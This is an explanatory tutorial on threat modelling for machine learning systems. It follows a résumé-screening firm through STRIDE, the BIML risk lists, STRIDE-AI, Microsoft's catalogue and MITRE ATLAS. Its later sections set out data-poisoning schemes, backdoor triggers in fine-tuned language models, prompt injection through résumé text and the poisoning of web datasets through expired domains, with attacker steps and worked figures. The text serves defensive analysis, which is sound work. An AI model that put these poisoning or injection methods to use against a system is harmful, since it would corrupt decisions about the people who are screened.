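# Listing threats to machine learning systems at each build step, and adding machine learning controls to ordinary software security

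## Threats, controls and the steps of building a machine learning system

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour depends partly on a model. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots all work this way. Such a system still runs on servers, databases and web pages, so its defenders face the problems of ordinary software security. An attacker can also target the training examples, the training run and the file of weights.

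The phrase "machine learning security" has two meanings, and some of the literature has mixed them. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) separates the "security of ML" from "ML for security". A bank that trains a model to catch fraud is using ML for security. When it asks who could corrupt that model, it is working on the security of ML, which is the subject of the threats and controls below. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, also separates threats *to* a learning system, which are the kind covered here, from threats *from* one, such as a phishing email that a model writes for a criminal.

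### The basic vocabulary, on a web login

When a customer signs in to a shop's website, the browser sends a username and password to a login service. The service compares them with a record in an account database and lets the customer in if they match.

An asset is something worth protecting. For a website with a login page, the accounts and password records are assets. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* also lists less tangible assets, such as customer trust and system availability. A threat is a way an asset could be harmed. For example, a criminal might take passwords leaked from another site and try each of them on the login page. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. In this example, the vulnerability is that the page accepts unlimited attempts, which can be true even if the code has no errors. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF)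 Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts bad security settings, incorrect trust assumptions and outdated risk analysis as vulnerabilities alongside coding flaws.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk. The shop could cap the number of attempts, or ask for a code from the customer's phone. A customer who types both the password and the code into a convincing fake page will still lose the account. That is residual risk, which NIST's glossary defines as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures.

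A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components trusted to different degrees. There is one between the browser and the login service, since anyone on the internet can send the service anything, and another between the service and the database. Microsoft advises checking the identity and permissions behind calls that cross a trust boundary, and treating the data as untrusted until the system has validated it.

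### Threat modelling with a diagram and six threat types

Threat modelling means working out from a system's design what could go wrong and what to do about it. It usually starts with a data-flow diagram, a simplified picture of the parts of a system and the data that moves between them. The diagram for the login has one outsider (the customer), one process (the login service), one data store (the account database) and four arrows: credentials in, answer out, query to the database, and record back. Dashed red lines across the arrows often mark the trust boundaries.

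The team then goes through the diagram with a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented in 1999, according to Packt's book chapter *STRIDE*. Each letter stands for a type of threat that violates one of the security properties in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*.

| Threat type | Property it violates | At the login |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A criminal signs in with a stolen password |
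| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes a password record in the database |
| Repudiation | Nonrepudiation | A customer denies having changed the delivery address, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An intruder copies the password records |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests keeps customers out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary customer reaches the administrator's page |

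Not every type of threat applies to every part. In a chart from Adam Shostack's 2014 book on threat modelling, reproduced by the engineering college Rose-Hulman, all six types apply to a process, two to an outsider (spoofing and repudiation) and three to a data flow (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service). The same three apply to a data store, with a question mark against repudiation. For the login, that makes 6 + 2 + 12 + 4 = 24 questions, which a team can get through in an afternoon. The questions should be as specific as those in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, such as how an attacker could change the authentication data.

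Microsoft used to have people brainstorm threats from a diagram and found that the exercise went much better with some structure, which is a practical reason to use a checklist. But the company also warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. To find them, it proposes writing down the design's security assumptions, such as "All signed-in users have benign intent", and asking what follows if each is false. A written threat should name the attacker, the preconditions, the action and the consequences, and the team should give each mitigation a work item and a test.

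### What a secure development lifecycle requires

Threat modelling mostly concerns design, while a secure development lifecycle spreads security work over a whole software project. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* required threat models during design, automated scanning of the code during implementation, and a concentrated "security push" of code review and testing. A team independent of the developers then had to do a final review before release. The current version, Microsoft's *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Practices*, also covers the systems that build and deploy the code, where an intruder could alter it before it reaches users, and the environment in which it runs. Microsoft's teams also define security and privacy requirements at the start of each product and update them as the product and the threats change.

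NIST's framework, the SSDF, is not tied to one company. It has four groups of practices: prepare the organisation (roles, training, management backing), protect the software from tampering, produce well-secured releases, and respond to the vulnerabilities that remain. It describes outcomes and lets the team choose the tools. Booth and colleagues recommend starting early because the same level of security generally takes less effort when a team deals with problems sooner. Their draft would add practices on continuous improvement and reliable updates. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still lists version 1.1 as the final text and offers a companion document with practices specific to AI model development.

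A team could do all of this for its code and never ask who wrote its training examples.

### A firm that screens job applications

That question is hard to avoid for a recruitment system in NIST (2026), an outline of a control overlay (a set of additions and adjustments to an organisation's existing controls). The system scans candidates' résumés, predicts who will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The organisation updates the model after successful or unsuccessful interviews and hires. The model may run on the organisation's own machines or at a cloud provider, and the input comes from the public. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and a moderate baseline of ordinary controls. The outline is a discussion draft from January 2026, but it is still the newest overlay text on the project's page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for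 Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* after a renaming in October.

Suppose a firm builds a system to score job applications. It downloads a language model from a public hub, fine-tunes it on several years of past applications and connects it to the firm's careers site. When an applicant uploads a résumé, the site extracts the text and the model scores it. Recruiters see the highest-scoring applicants first. The firm periodically retrains the model on hiring outcomes.

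Using a language model departs from NIST's case, which concerns only predictive AI. A language model can respond to instructions that an applicant puts in a résumé. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI and expects organisations that use several types of AI to combine the overlays.

The firm's assets include the applicants' personal data, the training records, the model weights, the availability of the site and a correct decision about each applicant. Microsoft observes that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, though failures there do the most lasting damage. A screening model that ranks the wrong people first has failed at its purpose, even if it leaks nothing and never crashes.

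### How the model is made

NIST divides the life of a machine learning system into training, deployment and maintenance, while McGraw and colleagues identify nine components, from raw data in the world to outputs. This section uses seven build steps, in roughly the order of Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, which are enough to show who handles what at the screening firm.

| Build step | Inputs | Outputs | Who can touch them |
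|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Past applications, interview notes, hiring results | A store of raw records | Past applicants, recruiters, any data vendor, storage administrators |
| Assembling the dataset | Raw records, cleaning scripts, labelling rules | Training, validation and test sets | Data engineers, labellers, anyone with write access to the store |
| Fine-tuning | Training set, downloaded model, training code, software libraries | New weights | The firm's engineers, the model's publisher, the libraries' maintainers |
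| Evaluation | Fine-tuned model, test set | Test results, a decision to release | Evaluators, anyone who can edit the test set |
| Storing and distributing | The chosen weights | A packaged model file | Administrators of the model store, automated build accounts |
| Serving | Model file, new applications | A score per applicant, logs | The public, site operators, recruiters |
| Retraining | Logged applications, new hiring results | A new version of the model | New applicants, recruiters, everyone in the rows above |

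Raw records arrive with gaps, duplicates and wrong labels. Cleaning deals with these, and may also remove names and addresses so that the model cannot later disclose them. Each change makes the dataset differ from its source, so Google recommends recording the operations (lineage). It also recommends keeping a broader provenance record, which is a verifiable, cryptographically signed account of where data and models came from and what changed them. The firm then labels each application with its outcome and sets some records aside for testing.

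Training uses the rest. In symbols, it looks for the weights *w* that make the average error

(1/n) Σ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is the i-th of n past applications, yᵢ is the recorded outcome, f(xᵢ; w) is the model's prediction and L measures how far the prediction falls from the outcome. The trainer passes over the data repeatedly and nudges the weights each time. A small model can start from random weights. A large language model costs too much for that, so the firm starts from the downloaded weights and adapts them. In fine-tuning as Google describes it, most weights stay frozen and only the last few computations change. Most of what the publisher put into the model therefore stays in it, welcome or not.

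The firm evaluates the model on the records it set aside. This guards against overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. The firm then picks one of the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and packages it as a file. Nobody can review that file as they would source code, because it contains too many numbers. Google advises treating a model as a program in which any change can have unpredictable effects.

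The two main ways to serve a model are to run it on a server that answers requests, as at the screening firm, or to ship it inside an application or device, which gives users a copy of the file. Either way, the software library used to train the model, or a compatible version, has to be present again to run it.

Retraining creates a feedback loop at this firm, because it learns how people performed only if it interviewed or hired them, and the model influenced who those people were. McGraw and colleagues list such loops among the risks in raw data. They also highlight the risk in "online" systems, which keep learning during use and which an attacker can slowly steer through ordinary input. The screening firm retrains in batches, so someone can check the new records first.

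### Data as part of the program

A developer wrote the login service's rule for what happens after a wrong password, but nobody at the screening firm writes the rule for what makes a good applicant. That rule comes from the formula above, in which the applicants supply every x and the recruiters' decisions shape every y. Outsiders have therefore influenced the product before it exists, without breaking into anything.

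Microsoft (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a login system that uses a model to recognise users. If an attacker poisons the training data so that the model accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, anyone with that picture can log in. The surrounding code may contain no bugs, so reviewing it would not reveal the problem. Microsoft concludes that training data and weights need as much protection as source code.

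Ordinary software also contains outsiders' work before release, in the form of open-source libraries, and Microsoft tells every software team to question the assumption that "our open-source dependencies don't have malicious code". But a reviewer can read a library's code and compare it with the previous version. A single odd résumé among thousands gives a reviewer little reason to suspect an attack, and no one can read its effect on the weights.

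### Trust boundaries at the screening firm

The firm's diagram contains the applicants, the careers site with its text extractor, the model server, the application database, the recruiters' screen, the training environment and the model store. Outside it stand the public hub and the repositories from which the firm downloads libraries. Trust boundaries run at least here:

- between applicants and the careers site, as at any web login
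- between the outside hub and repositories and the training environment
- between the application database and the training data
- between the recruiters, who record outcomes, and the training data
- between the training environment and the live model server
- between the model's score and the recruiter who acts on it

A conventional review would quickly find the first two boundaries but could easily miss the third, because the firm owns both sides of it. An applicant's text crosses the first boundary to be scored and later crosses the third to be used as training data. Checking that the text is a valid document and free of malware is enough for scoring, but it does little to show whether the firm should train on it.

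In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) include such lines in threat modelling. They tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. They also ask who can contribute to the datasets, whether the system trains on user-supplied input, and how the team would know if someone had tampered with the data. At the screening firm, any member of the public can contribute, the system does train on user-supplied input, and the firm may not know how it would detect tampering. Marshall and colleagues point out that security engineers and data scientists seldom share skills, so the firm needs both for the review. The guidance supplements Microsoft's existing lifecycle because neglecting traditional threats helps to enable the newer attacks.

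In its more recent account, Microsoft goes further and says that AI systems "collapse" the clear trust boundaries of conventional software. That seems too strong for the screening firm, since an engineer could draw and guard every boundary in the list. But inside the model server, the separation between the firm's instruction to score the résumé and the résumé itself does collapse, because the language model receives both as one run of text, and no line on the diagram can keep them apart.

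## Ways of listing the threats to a machine learning system

A team that applies STRIDE to the screening firm's diagram may find that the connection between the application database and the training data is well protected, and move on without considering the people who wrote the applications.

Several groups have published lists of threats specific to machine learning, which make this kind of omission less likely. The lists are arranged by part of the system, by asset, by type of attack, or by what an attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. The arrangement affects which threats a team notices, so it helps to follow one threat through all four.

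Suppose a company sells a worthless certificate and wants the firm's model to favour applicants who list it. The company pays well-qualified people to apply with the certificate on their résumés. Recruiters interview some of them, hire a few and record good outcomes. When the firm retrains, the model learns to associate the certificate with success and gives high scores to weak applicants who bought it. This is data poisoning without a break-in. The company controls the text of the applications but relies on recruiters to record the good outcomes. It could also bribe a recruiter to record good outcomes for applicants who did badly.

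### By component

McGraw and colleagues wrote their 2020 analysis for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which McGraw runs. Their nine components are raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (the program that runs the trained model) and outputs. An analyst matches each component to a part of the real system and then works through the risks listed under it. They demonstrate the matching on Google's neural translation system, where the raw data include Wikipedia and news sites, and dataset assembly involves pairing sentences in two languages.

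McGraw and colleagues count 78 risks. Their list has 79 entries, 69 under the components and ten for the system as a whole, but two entries share a number.

Poisoning is the first threat listed under datasets, with the label data:1:poisoning. An attacker may manipulate the raw data, the assembly or the finished datasets, possibly in a coordinated way. The advice is to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and to what extent. For the certificate scheme, the fraction depends on what the firm counts. Say the firm received 20,000 applications, 100 of them arranged by the seller, and interviewed 1,000 people, 50 of them from the seller. The seller then supplied 0.5% of the applications but 5% of the records with a real outcome.

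The entry is less helpful about controls. It lists two after the dataset risks, both about how similar the training, validation and test sets are. The controls for raw data are more relevant. They include statistical checks for outliers, and version control with a log of changes. But an outlier check may not flag the seller's applications, because real, well-qualified people wrote them.

The bribed recruiter belongs under a different entry, data:6:supervisor, which covers someone who deliberately mislabels examples, such as by counting every tank in a satellite photo as two. A system-wide entry on insiders includes the remark that data poisoning is a good choice for an insider who wants to avoid detection. The entries on untrustworthy sources, annotation and online learning are also relevant to this scheme, so a team that read only the entry called "poisoning" would see only part of it.

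Adam Shostack raised this kind of overlap soon after publication, in a *Threat Model Thursday* post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He could not tell, for example, which problems belonged under the confidentiality of raw data and which under its storage. He also found the risks too dissimilar, since some were things an attacker could do, some were things that could go wrong, and others were consequences, such as legal trouble. He saw the document as an analysis more than a tool for doing analyses, and asked when a team should use the long list, since working through it looked like much more work than a STRIDE session. He withdrew a complaint that the institute's top ten risks were not tied to the longer list.

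The overlap is a real drawback, as the certificate scheme shows, but mixing attacks with engineering mistakes is easier to defend. McGraw and colleagues include the mistakes on purpose, because they think an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure. One entry covers metadata. If a classifier's dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photos and its cat pictures are mostly Facebook memes, it may learn to distinguish the two kinds of file instead of the animals. Similarly, if the screening firm gave its model the date of each application, the model might learn to favor people who applied in a month when the firm was hiring heavily. Another entry covers discrimination by sex, race or age when a model trained on biased data is used in decisions, including those about employment. Either flaw could harm more applicants than the certificate seller does, even without an attacker.

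BIML partly answered the question of how to use its list in 2024, when it published a version for large language models with 81 risks. BIML presents this version as an example of adapting the original list to a particular kind of system. The institute now calls the original list the "BIML-78", a name Shostack gave it after complaining that the lists had no names.

In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw says the nine components are the same, but the main change is that four of them (dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation) are now inside a "black box" controlled by the company that built the base model. These four account for 23 of the 81 risks. McGraw wants regulators to make such companies disclose what went into the box, much as food companies list what is in a can.

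The screening firm has to go through these four components twice, once for the model it downloaded and once for its own fine-tuning. It can answer few of the questions about the downloaded model. The certificate scheme falls entirely within the fine-tuning, which the firm controls.

### By asset and the way it fails

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) keeps the six STRIDE threats but starts from assets. The analyst lists what each stage of the life cycle produces, works out how each item could fail, and decides which security property the failure would break. That property determines the STRIDE threat. The method covers seven kinds of data asset in detail: requirements, raw data, labelled data, validation data, augmented data (real examples plus altered or generated ones), test cases held back for later checks, and the model's answers.

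Mauri and Damiani rewrote the six security properties to match the ways machine learning assets fail. Availability usually means that a service is running, but in STRIDE-AI it means that the model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise. An attacker who ruins a model by poisoning its data has therefore caused a denial of service, even if the server never goes down.

Their definition of confidentiality is more formal. Let f be the training set and F the model trained on it. Remove one record, e, put a random record r in its place, and train again:

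f′ = f − {e} + {r}, which gives a model F′.

The training set is confidential if someone who observes F in use can infer the same information about e as someone who observes F′. At the screening firm, e might be the record of one person's failed interview. A model that answers by looking up the most similar training record cannot meet this standard, because its training records are part of the model.

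For the certificate scheme, the relevant asset is labelled data. The data fails when someone deletes enough records, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. These failures compromise authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering.

Mauri and Damiani work through this entry for a European renewable energy company that predicts equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign the readings they send. The company's platform then labels the readings and passes the training set to the model. The ways of tampering form a tree, with one branch for injecting false records and another for flipping the labels on genuine ones. The analyst can delete the injection branch because the readings are signed. The label-flipping branch stays because the signatures don't cover the labels, which are added later.

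The bribed recruiter can falsify labels, just as someone who flips them on the platform can. Verifying applicants' identities would show who sent each résumé but do nothing about a false outcome entered weeks later. STRIDE-AI is most useful here because it leads the analyst to ask when each part of a record was created and who vouches for it.

It works less well for the honest-looking applications. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as preventing *unauthorised* third parties from changing or adding to the data, but the certificate seller's applicants had permission because the firm had invited them to apply. The general mapping also omits tampering from its four threats to raw data, even though one of the attacks described alongside it involves stealthily modifying raw data. Mauri and Damiani do assign tampering to raw data in the energy case, but an analyst who followed the general table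 literally could overlook it.

Mauri and Damiani decide which threats to fix first using DREAD, an older scoring method that rates a threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering with the energy company's training data averages (7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4, and spoofing averages (5 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7) / 5 = 4.0. Both count as medium risks. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, so a gap of 0.4 should not determine which threat to fix first.

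STRIDE-AI also covers some failures that involve no attacker, such as raw data that do not represent the people or things the model will be used on. These failures can be awkward to fit into STRIDE's categories. For example, STRIDE-AI puts defective requirements under denial of service, although Mauri and Damiani know of no direct attacks on requirements.

### By type of attack

The catalogue by Marshall and colleagues has eleven numbered threats, a few of them with variants. Each entry gives mitigations, "traditional parallels" (the nearest equivalents in ordinary software security) and usually a severity rating. A security engineer who has never trained a model can start from the parallels.

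| Threat | What the attacker does | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to change or weaken the answer | Elevation of privilege, or temporary denial of service | Critical or important |
| Targeted poisoning | Contaminates training data so that chosen cases go wrong | A trojaned machine on the network | Critical |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Spoils the dataset as a whole | Denial of service by an authenticated user | Important |
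| Model inversion | Recovers private training data from answers | Covert information disclosure | Important, or critical for personal data |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | A privacy matter | Not rated |
| Model stealing | Recreates the model from its answers | Read-only tampering or information disclosure | Important or moderate |
| Reprogramming | Turns the model to a task its maker did not intend | Abuse of a service | Important to critical |
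| Physical adversarial example | Misleads the model through something in the physical world | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important or moderate |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a shared model that others reuse | A compromised outside dependency | Critical |
| Backdoored model | Trains a customer's model with hidden behaviour | A compromised software update | Critical |
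| Software dependencies | Exploits an ordinary flaw beneath the model | A web server vulnerability | Up to critical |

The table has twelve rows because the two kinds of poisoning share a number. A review starts with groups of questions, each of which points to some of the threats. For example, a team should be able to say whether it could trace a bad record to when it entered the dataset, and whether it could return to an earlier version of the model. Another question is about data that are properly formatted but deliberately biased, as in the certificate scheme.

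The matching entry is targeted poisoning. Marshall and colleagues give the example of people who submit antivirus software as malware so that a detector learns to block it. Like the seller, these people send in something misleading through an ordinary channel. The traditional parallel is a compromised machine through which an attacker stays on the network. The damage here also lasts, since the certificate keeps its effect until the firm retrains without the seller's records. But an engineer who finds a compromised machine looks for a break-in, and there was none at the screening firm. The mitigations may also miss this attack, because they largely assume that poisoned records are outliers, which the seller's may not be.

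The severity ratings also need care because they apply to a type of attack, not to a particular system. Marshall and colleagues leave membership inference unrated because they regard it as a privacy issue, not a security issue. But an employer could use it on a recruitment firm's model to learn that one of its staff has been applying for jobs elsewhere.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) reviews the guidance together with Microsoft's companion paper on how machine learning fails. Shostack's main complaint is the lack of diagrams. In one scenario from the companion paper, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a normal scan looks abnormal, supposedly without special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would need special privileges to get the altered image back into the hospital's image store. He would also call the attack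 tampering, in the traditional sense.

His argument is convincing for the hospital but not for the screening firm. A diagram of the firm shows that its upload page is open to everyone, so applicants need no privileges to submit a misleading résumé.

Shostack was also surprised to find so little about bias, and mentioned software that rates résumés differently when the names fit racial stereotypes. By contrast, three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolls or bad publicity. He worried that a long set of review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modelling until just before release. He suggested writing the questions in the future tense, such as "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?", so that teams would ask them while they could still change the design. A response on a Berryville blog led him to add that such lists should have names and version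 numbers. The screening firm would do better to ask early, since it might then decide not to retrain on outcomes.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also classifies attacks, but along several dimensions at once. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026), in its entry *Adversarial Machine Learning*, names them as the type of machine learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The certificate scheme can be described on each of them:

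- Method: a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Stage: training, using applications that the firm collected while the system was in use
- Goal: high scores for people with the certificate, and no visible change for anyone else
- Capabilities: adding records, but not choosing their outcomes
- Knowledge: that the firm retrains on its hiring results, and little else

Bribing a recruiter differs from the other scheme only in the attacker's capabilities, but it calls for different controls. A team that used a single label such as "poisoning" could easily treat the two schemes as one. However, a model that discriminates because past recruiters did has no attacker, so every dimension that describes the attacker is blank.

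### By the attacker's tactic

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a knowledge base of attacks on AI called ATLAS. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that traditional cybersecurity models are still essential but do not fully cover the ways into a system that AI introduces. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* contains a matrix of tactics and techniques, along with mitigations and case studies. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given point, such as getting access, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

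To use this arrangement, the firm describes the certificate scheme step by step from the seller's point of view. The seller learns that the firm retrains on hiring outcomes, perhaps from an advertisement for a data engineer. The seller recruits qualified people and has them apply over several months. After the retraining, the seller checks that a weak applicant with the certificate now gets an interview, and starts selling. The firm looks for techniques that match each step and for ways to interfere with them.

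The other lists concentrate on the moment when bad records enter the data, while the story also covers what happens before and after. The firm could say less in public about how it retrains. It could look into why a certificate that hardly anyone used to mention has become common among the people it interviews, or run a few invented applications through the new model before release to see how much weight it gives the certificate. Security teams that track intruders through a network will find these ideas familiar. The weakness of the story is that it depends on there being an attacker whose moves can be traced, and there would be none if the model had come to favour a harmless certificate by accident.

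ATLAS also records how strong the evidence for a technique is, in a "technique maturity" field added in version 5.0.0 in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The label "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The field helps a team avoid giving a laboratory result the same urgency as an established criminal practice.

That release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, version 5.1.0 in November had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026. Some recent additions cover AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Citations of ATLAS techniques should include the version.

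### Whether a list can be complete

The addition of eighteen techniques in about two months is a sign that the earlier list was incomplete, although some of the growth may come from splitting up or documenting known attacks. NIST also treats its taxonomy as unfinished. In a presentation, Vassilev describes it as maintained annually and asks for information about the latest attacks and new terms that need standardising. The editions he lists are from 2023 and 2025, so it has been updated less often than once a year.

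A checklist can be complete only in the sense that it covers every combination of part and threat type, such as the 24 for the login page in the previous section. A combination like "tampering with a data flow" includes an open-ended class of attacks, and someone still has to think of the particular one. Shostack + Friends Blog makes this point about perturbation, which Shostack would not expect a STRIDE analysis to find unless the analysts had special training.

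McGraw and colleagues argue that a risk to their generic system will almost certainly apply to any specific one. A specific system may also have risks that the generic one lacks, which they acknowledge by saying that each design deserves its own analysis.

Prompt injection, where text in the input makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, is a rough test of the two oldest lists because it became a major concern only after they appeared. Neither mentions it by name. The closest entry in Microsoft's catalogue is reprogramming, where a crafted query makes a system perform a task its maker did not intend. The example is a face recognition service that outsiders build into harmful apps, and the expected response is to disable the offender's account. That would not help the screening firm much against an instruction hidden in a résumé, which may take effect before anyone knows there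 is an offender. The Berryville analysis comes closer to the cause. Its entry on programming interfaces warns that bad things happen when data and commands mix. A team that read it in 2020 would have had the right general idea but would have had to work out the attack for itself.

The security company Duo's news site reported that the top risk on the institute's 2024 list was recursive pollution, where bad output from language models ends up in the data used to train later ones. This risk had a clearer precedent in the 2020 analysis, which had an entry on feedback loops with a story that Google Translate had once learned from its own translations. That entry was not in the 2020 top ten. Here the threat was listed but ranked too low, at least for the systems that came later.

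McGraw objects more generally to relying on known attacks. In McGraw and Farrow, he complains that NIST has been collecting attacks in the belief that a new system that withstands them is secure. That may be unfair to NIST, since Vassilev is asking for new attacks, but the objection to the practice is sound. If the firm tried every technique in ATLAS on its model without success, it would still know nothing about a technique that nobody had added yet.

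Some attacks are also hard to see in a list because the list separates the risks they combine. McGraw and colleagues describe an attack as a coordinated exploit of several risks. The certificate scheme works because anyone can apply, the model is retrained on hiring outcomes, and nobody checks for new patterns among successful applicants. Each of these risks is tolerable by itself, and a list organized by component puts them in different places. McGraw and colleagues also distinguish manipulating an input, which affects the answer to that input, from manipulating data, which affects answers to later inputs. A résumé sent to the screening firm can do both. Someone has to connect the risks, either in a narrative of the attacker's moves or in a tree like the one in STRIDE-AI.

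### Too many threats

More entries do not always help. The screening firm's diagram has four outsiders (applicants, recruiters, the model hub and the library repositories), four processes (the careers site, the model server, the recruiters' screen and the training environment) and two data stores. With fourteen arrows between them, the STRIDE chart that gave 24 questions for the login gives

4 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 14 × 3 = 82.

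None of the 82 covers what the model has learned. The firm would then add the Berryville risks, or 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques from ATLAS. McGraw and colleagues call their own list "somewhat dauntingly large". A team faced with a couple of hundred entries may tick them off without thinking hard about any.

The quickest way to shorten the list is to establish who trains and runs the model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes organisations that train their own model from those that operate someone else's and those that call one over the internet. A firm that only sent résumés to an outside model could leave its provider to handle most threats to stored weights. The screening firm operates a downloaded model and trains it further, so it can remove fewer entries, though it can still drop those about sensors, physical objects and self-driving cars.

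Another way is to test attacks on the system. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, diagrammed a small image classifier called Husky AI in Microsoft's threat modelling tool to find attacks to carry out in later posts. The screening firm could test the certificate scheme by adding fifty invented applications to a copy of its training data, retraining, and measuring how much the certificate raises a score, which would be more informative than a severity rating.

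### The lack of tests

There is little evidence about which of these methods finds the most threats. McGraw and colleagues, Marshall and colleagues, and Mauri and Damiani all give examples, and Mauri and Damiani also present an industrial case study. None of them reports how many threats a team found with the method or how many it missed. Mauri and Damiani chose the energy system and analysed it themselves, so the case study shows that the method can produce sensible results when they apply it, but not what an ordinary security team would get from it.

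Researchers could test the lists without much difficulty by planting a dozen weaknesses in a system like the screening firm's, giving each of several teams a different list, and recording what each team found and how long it took. In 2020 Shostack + Friends Blog suggested a simpler test, measuring how well the Berryville analysis worked for its intended readers. Shostack suspected that it would suit specialists in machine learning security better than ordinary engineers or security staff.

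Without such results, the screening firm has to choose a way of listing threats by which threats each one makes easy to see. STRIDE-AI would lead it to the recruiters' labels, and the seller's story would lead it to the long series of honest-looking applications. It would need the Berryville list to find the biased hiring records, which can cause harm without an attacker.

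## Threats to data collection and dataset assembly

The certificate scheme works without a break-in because training minimises the average error over all records, and the seller's records count towards that average as much as anyone else's.

### How planted records change a model

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the error that a poisoned training run minimises as

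L_ε(w) = (1 − ε) L_P(w) + ε L_Q(w)

Here w is the weights, L_P is the average error on clean data, L_Q is the average error on the poison, and ε is the poisoned fraction. When ε is small, the weights have to fit the clean data well. But if the poison concerns cases that the clean data hardly cover, the weights can fit both.

In the earlier example, 50 of the firm's 1,000 interview records came from the seller, so ε = 0.05. Of the 950 genuine applicants, 285 had a successful interview. Ten of the 950 listed the certificate, and two of those ten succeeded. Of the seller's 50 applicants, 40 succeeded. Take a very simple model that gives one score, p, to everyone with the certificate and another score to everyone else. An outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the error is the squared difference between score and outcome. For the 60 people with the certificate, training minimises

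(1/60) [ 42(1 − p)² + 18p² ]

which is smallest at p = 42/60 = 0.7. Without the seller's records, p would be 2/10 = 0.2. Everyone else's score is 283/940, or about 0.3, with or without the seller. A test on ordinary applicants would therefore show nothing wrong.

Collecting more genuine records helps less than one might expect. If the firm doubled them with similar ones, p would fall only to 44/70, or 0.63. If no genuine applicant had the certificate, p would be 40/50 = 0.8 however many genuine records the firm added. In this model, only other records that mention the certificate can dilute the seller's. A language model is messier because it uses the same weights for every applicant, but the example shows why a small share of the data can have a large effect on a few cases.

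### What the attacker wants, and whether the labels are true

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse in general. A competitor might flood the firm with nonsense applications so that its scores become useless. This takes a lot of poisoned data. Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the damage on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. They used larger fractions than backdoor researchers do.

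Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers in cases the attacker has chosen. A backdoor does the same, but only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase that nobody would write by accident. The two overlap in the screening firm's case, because a certificate that hardly anyone else holds works much like a trigger.

Poisoned records can have false or correct labels. The bribed recruiter enters false outcomes, which a colleague might catch by re-examining the interviews. The seller's well-qualified applicants earned their good outcomes, so rechecking those labels would only confirm that they are correct.

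Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give another example of harmless-looking answers in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a language model on 600 requests to name a bird, each headed with the name Michael and answered with a real but obsolete name from an 1838 book. They also included 20,000 requests headed with other names and answered with current bird names. The model then took on a 19th-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to general questions from "Michael", but rarely for anyone else. An editor might have updated the old bird names, but would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

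### Buying part of a dataset

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get malicious data into the training set. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions. Users download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different image at the old address.

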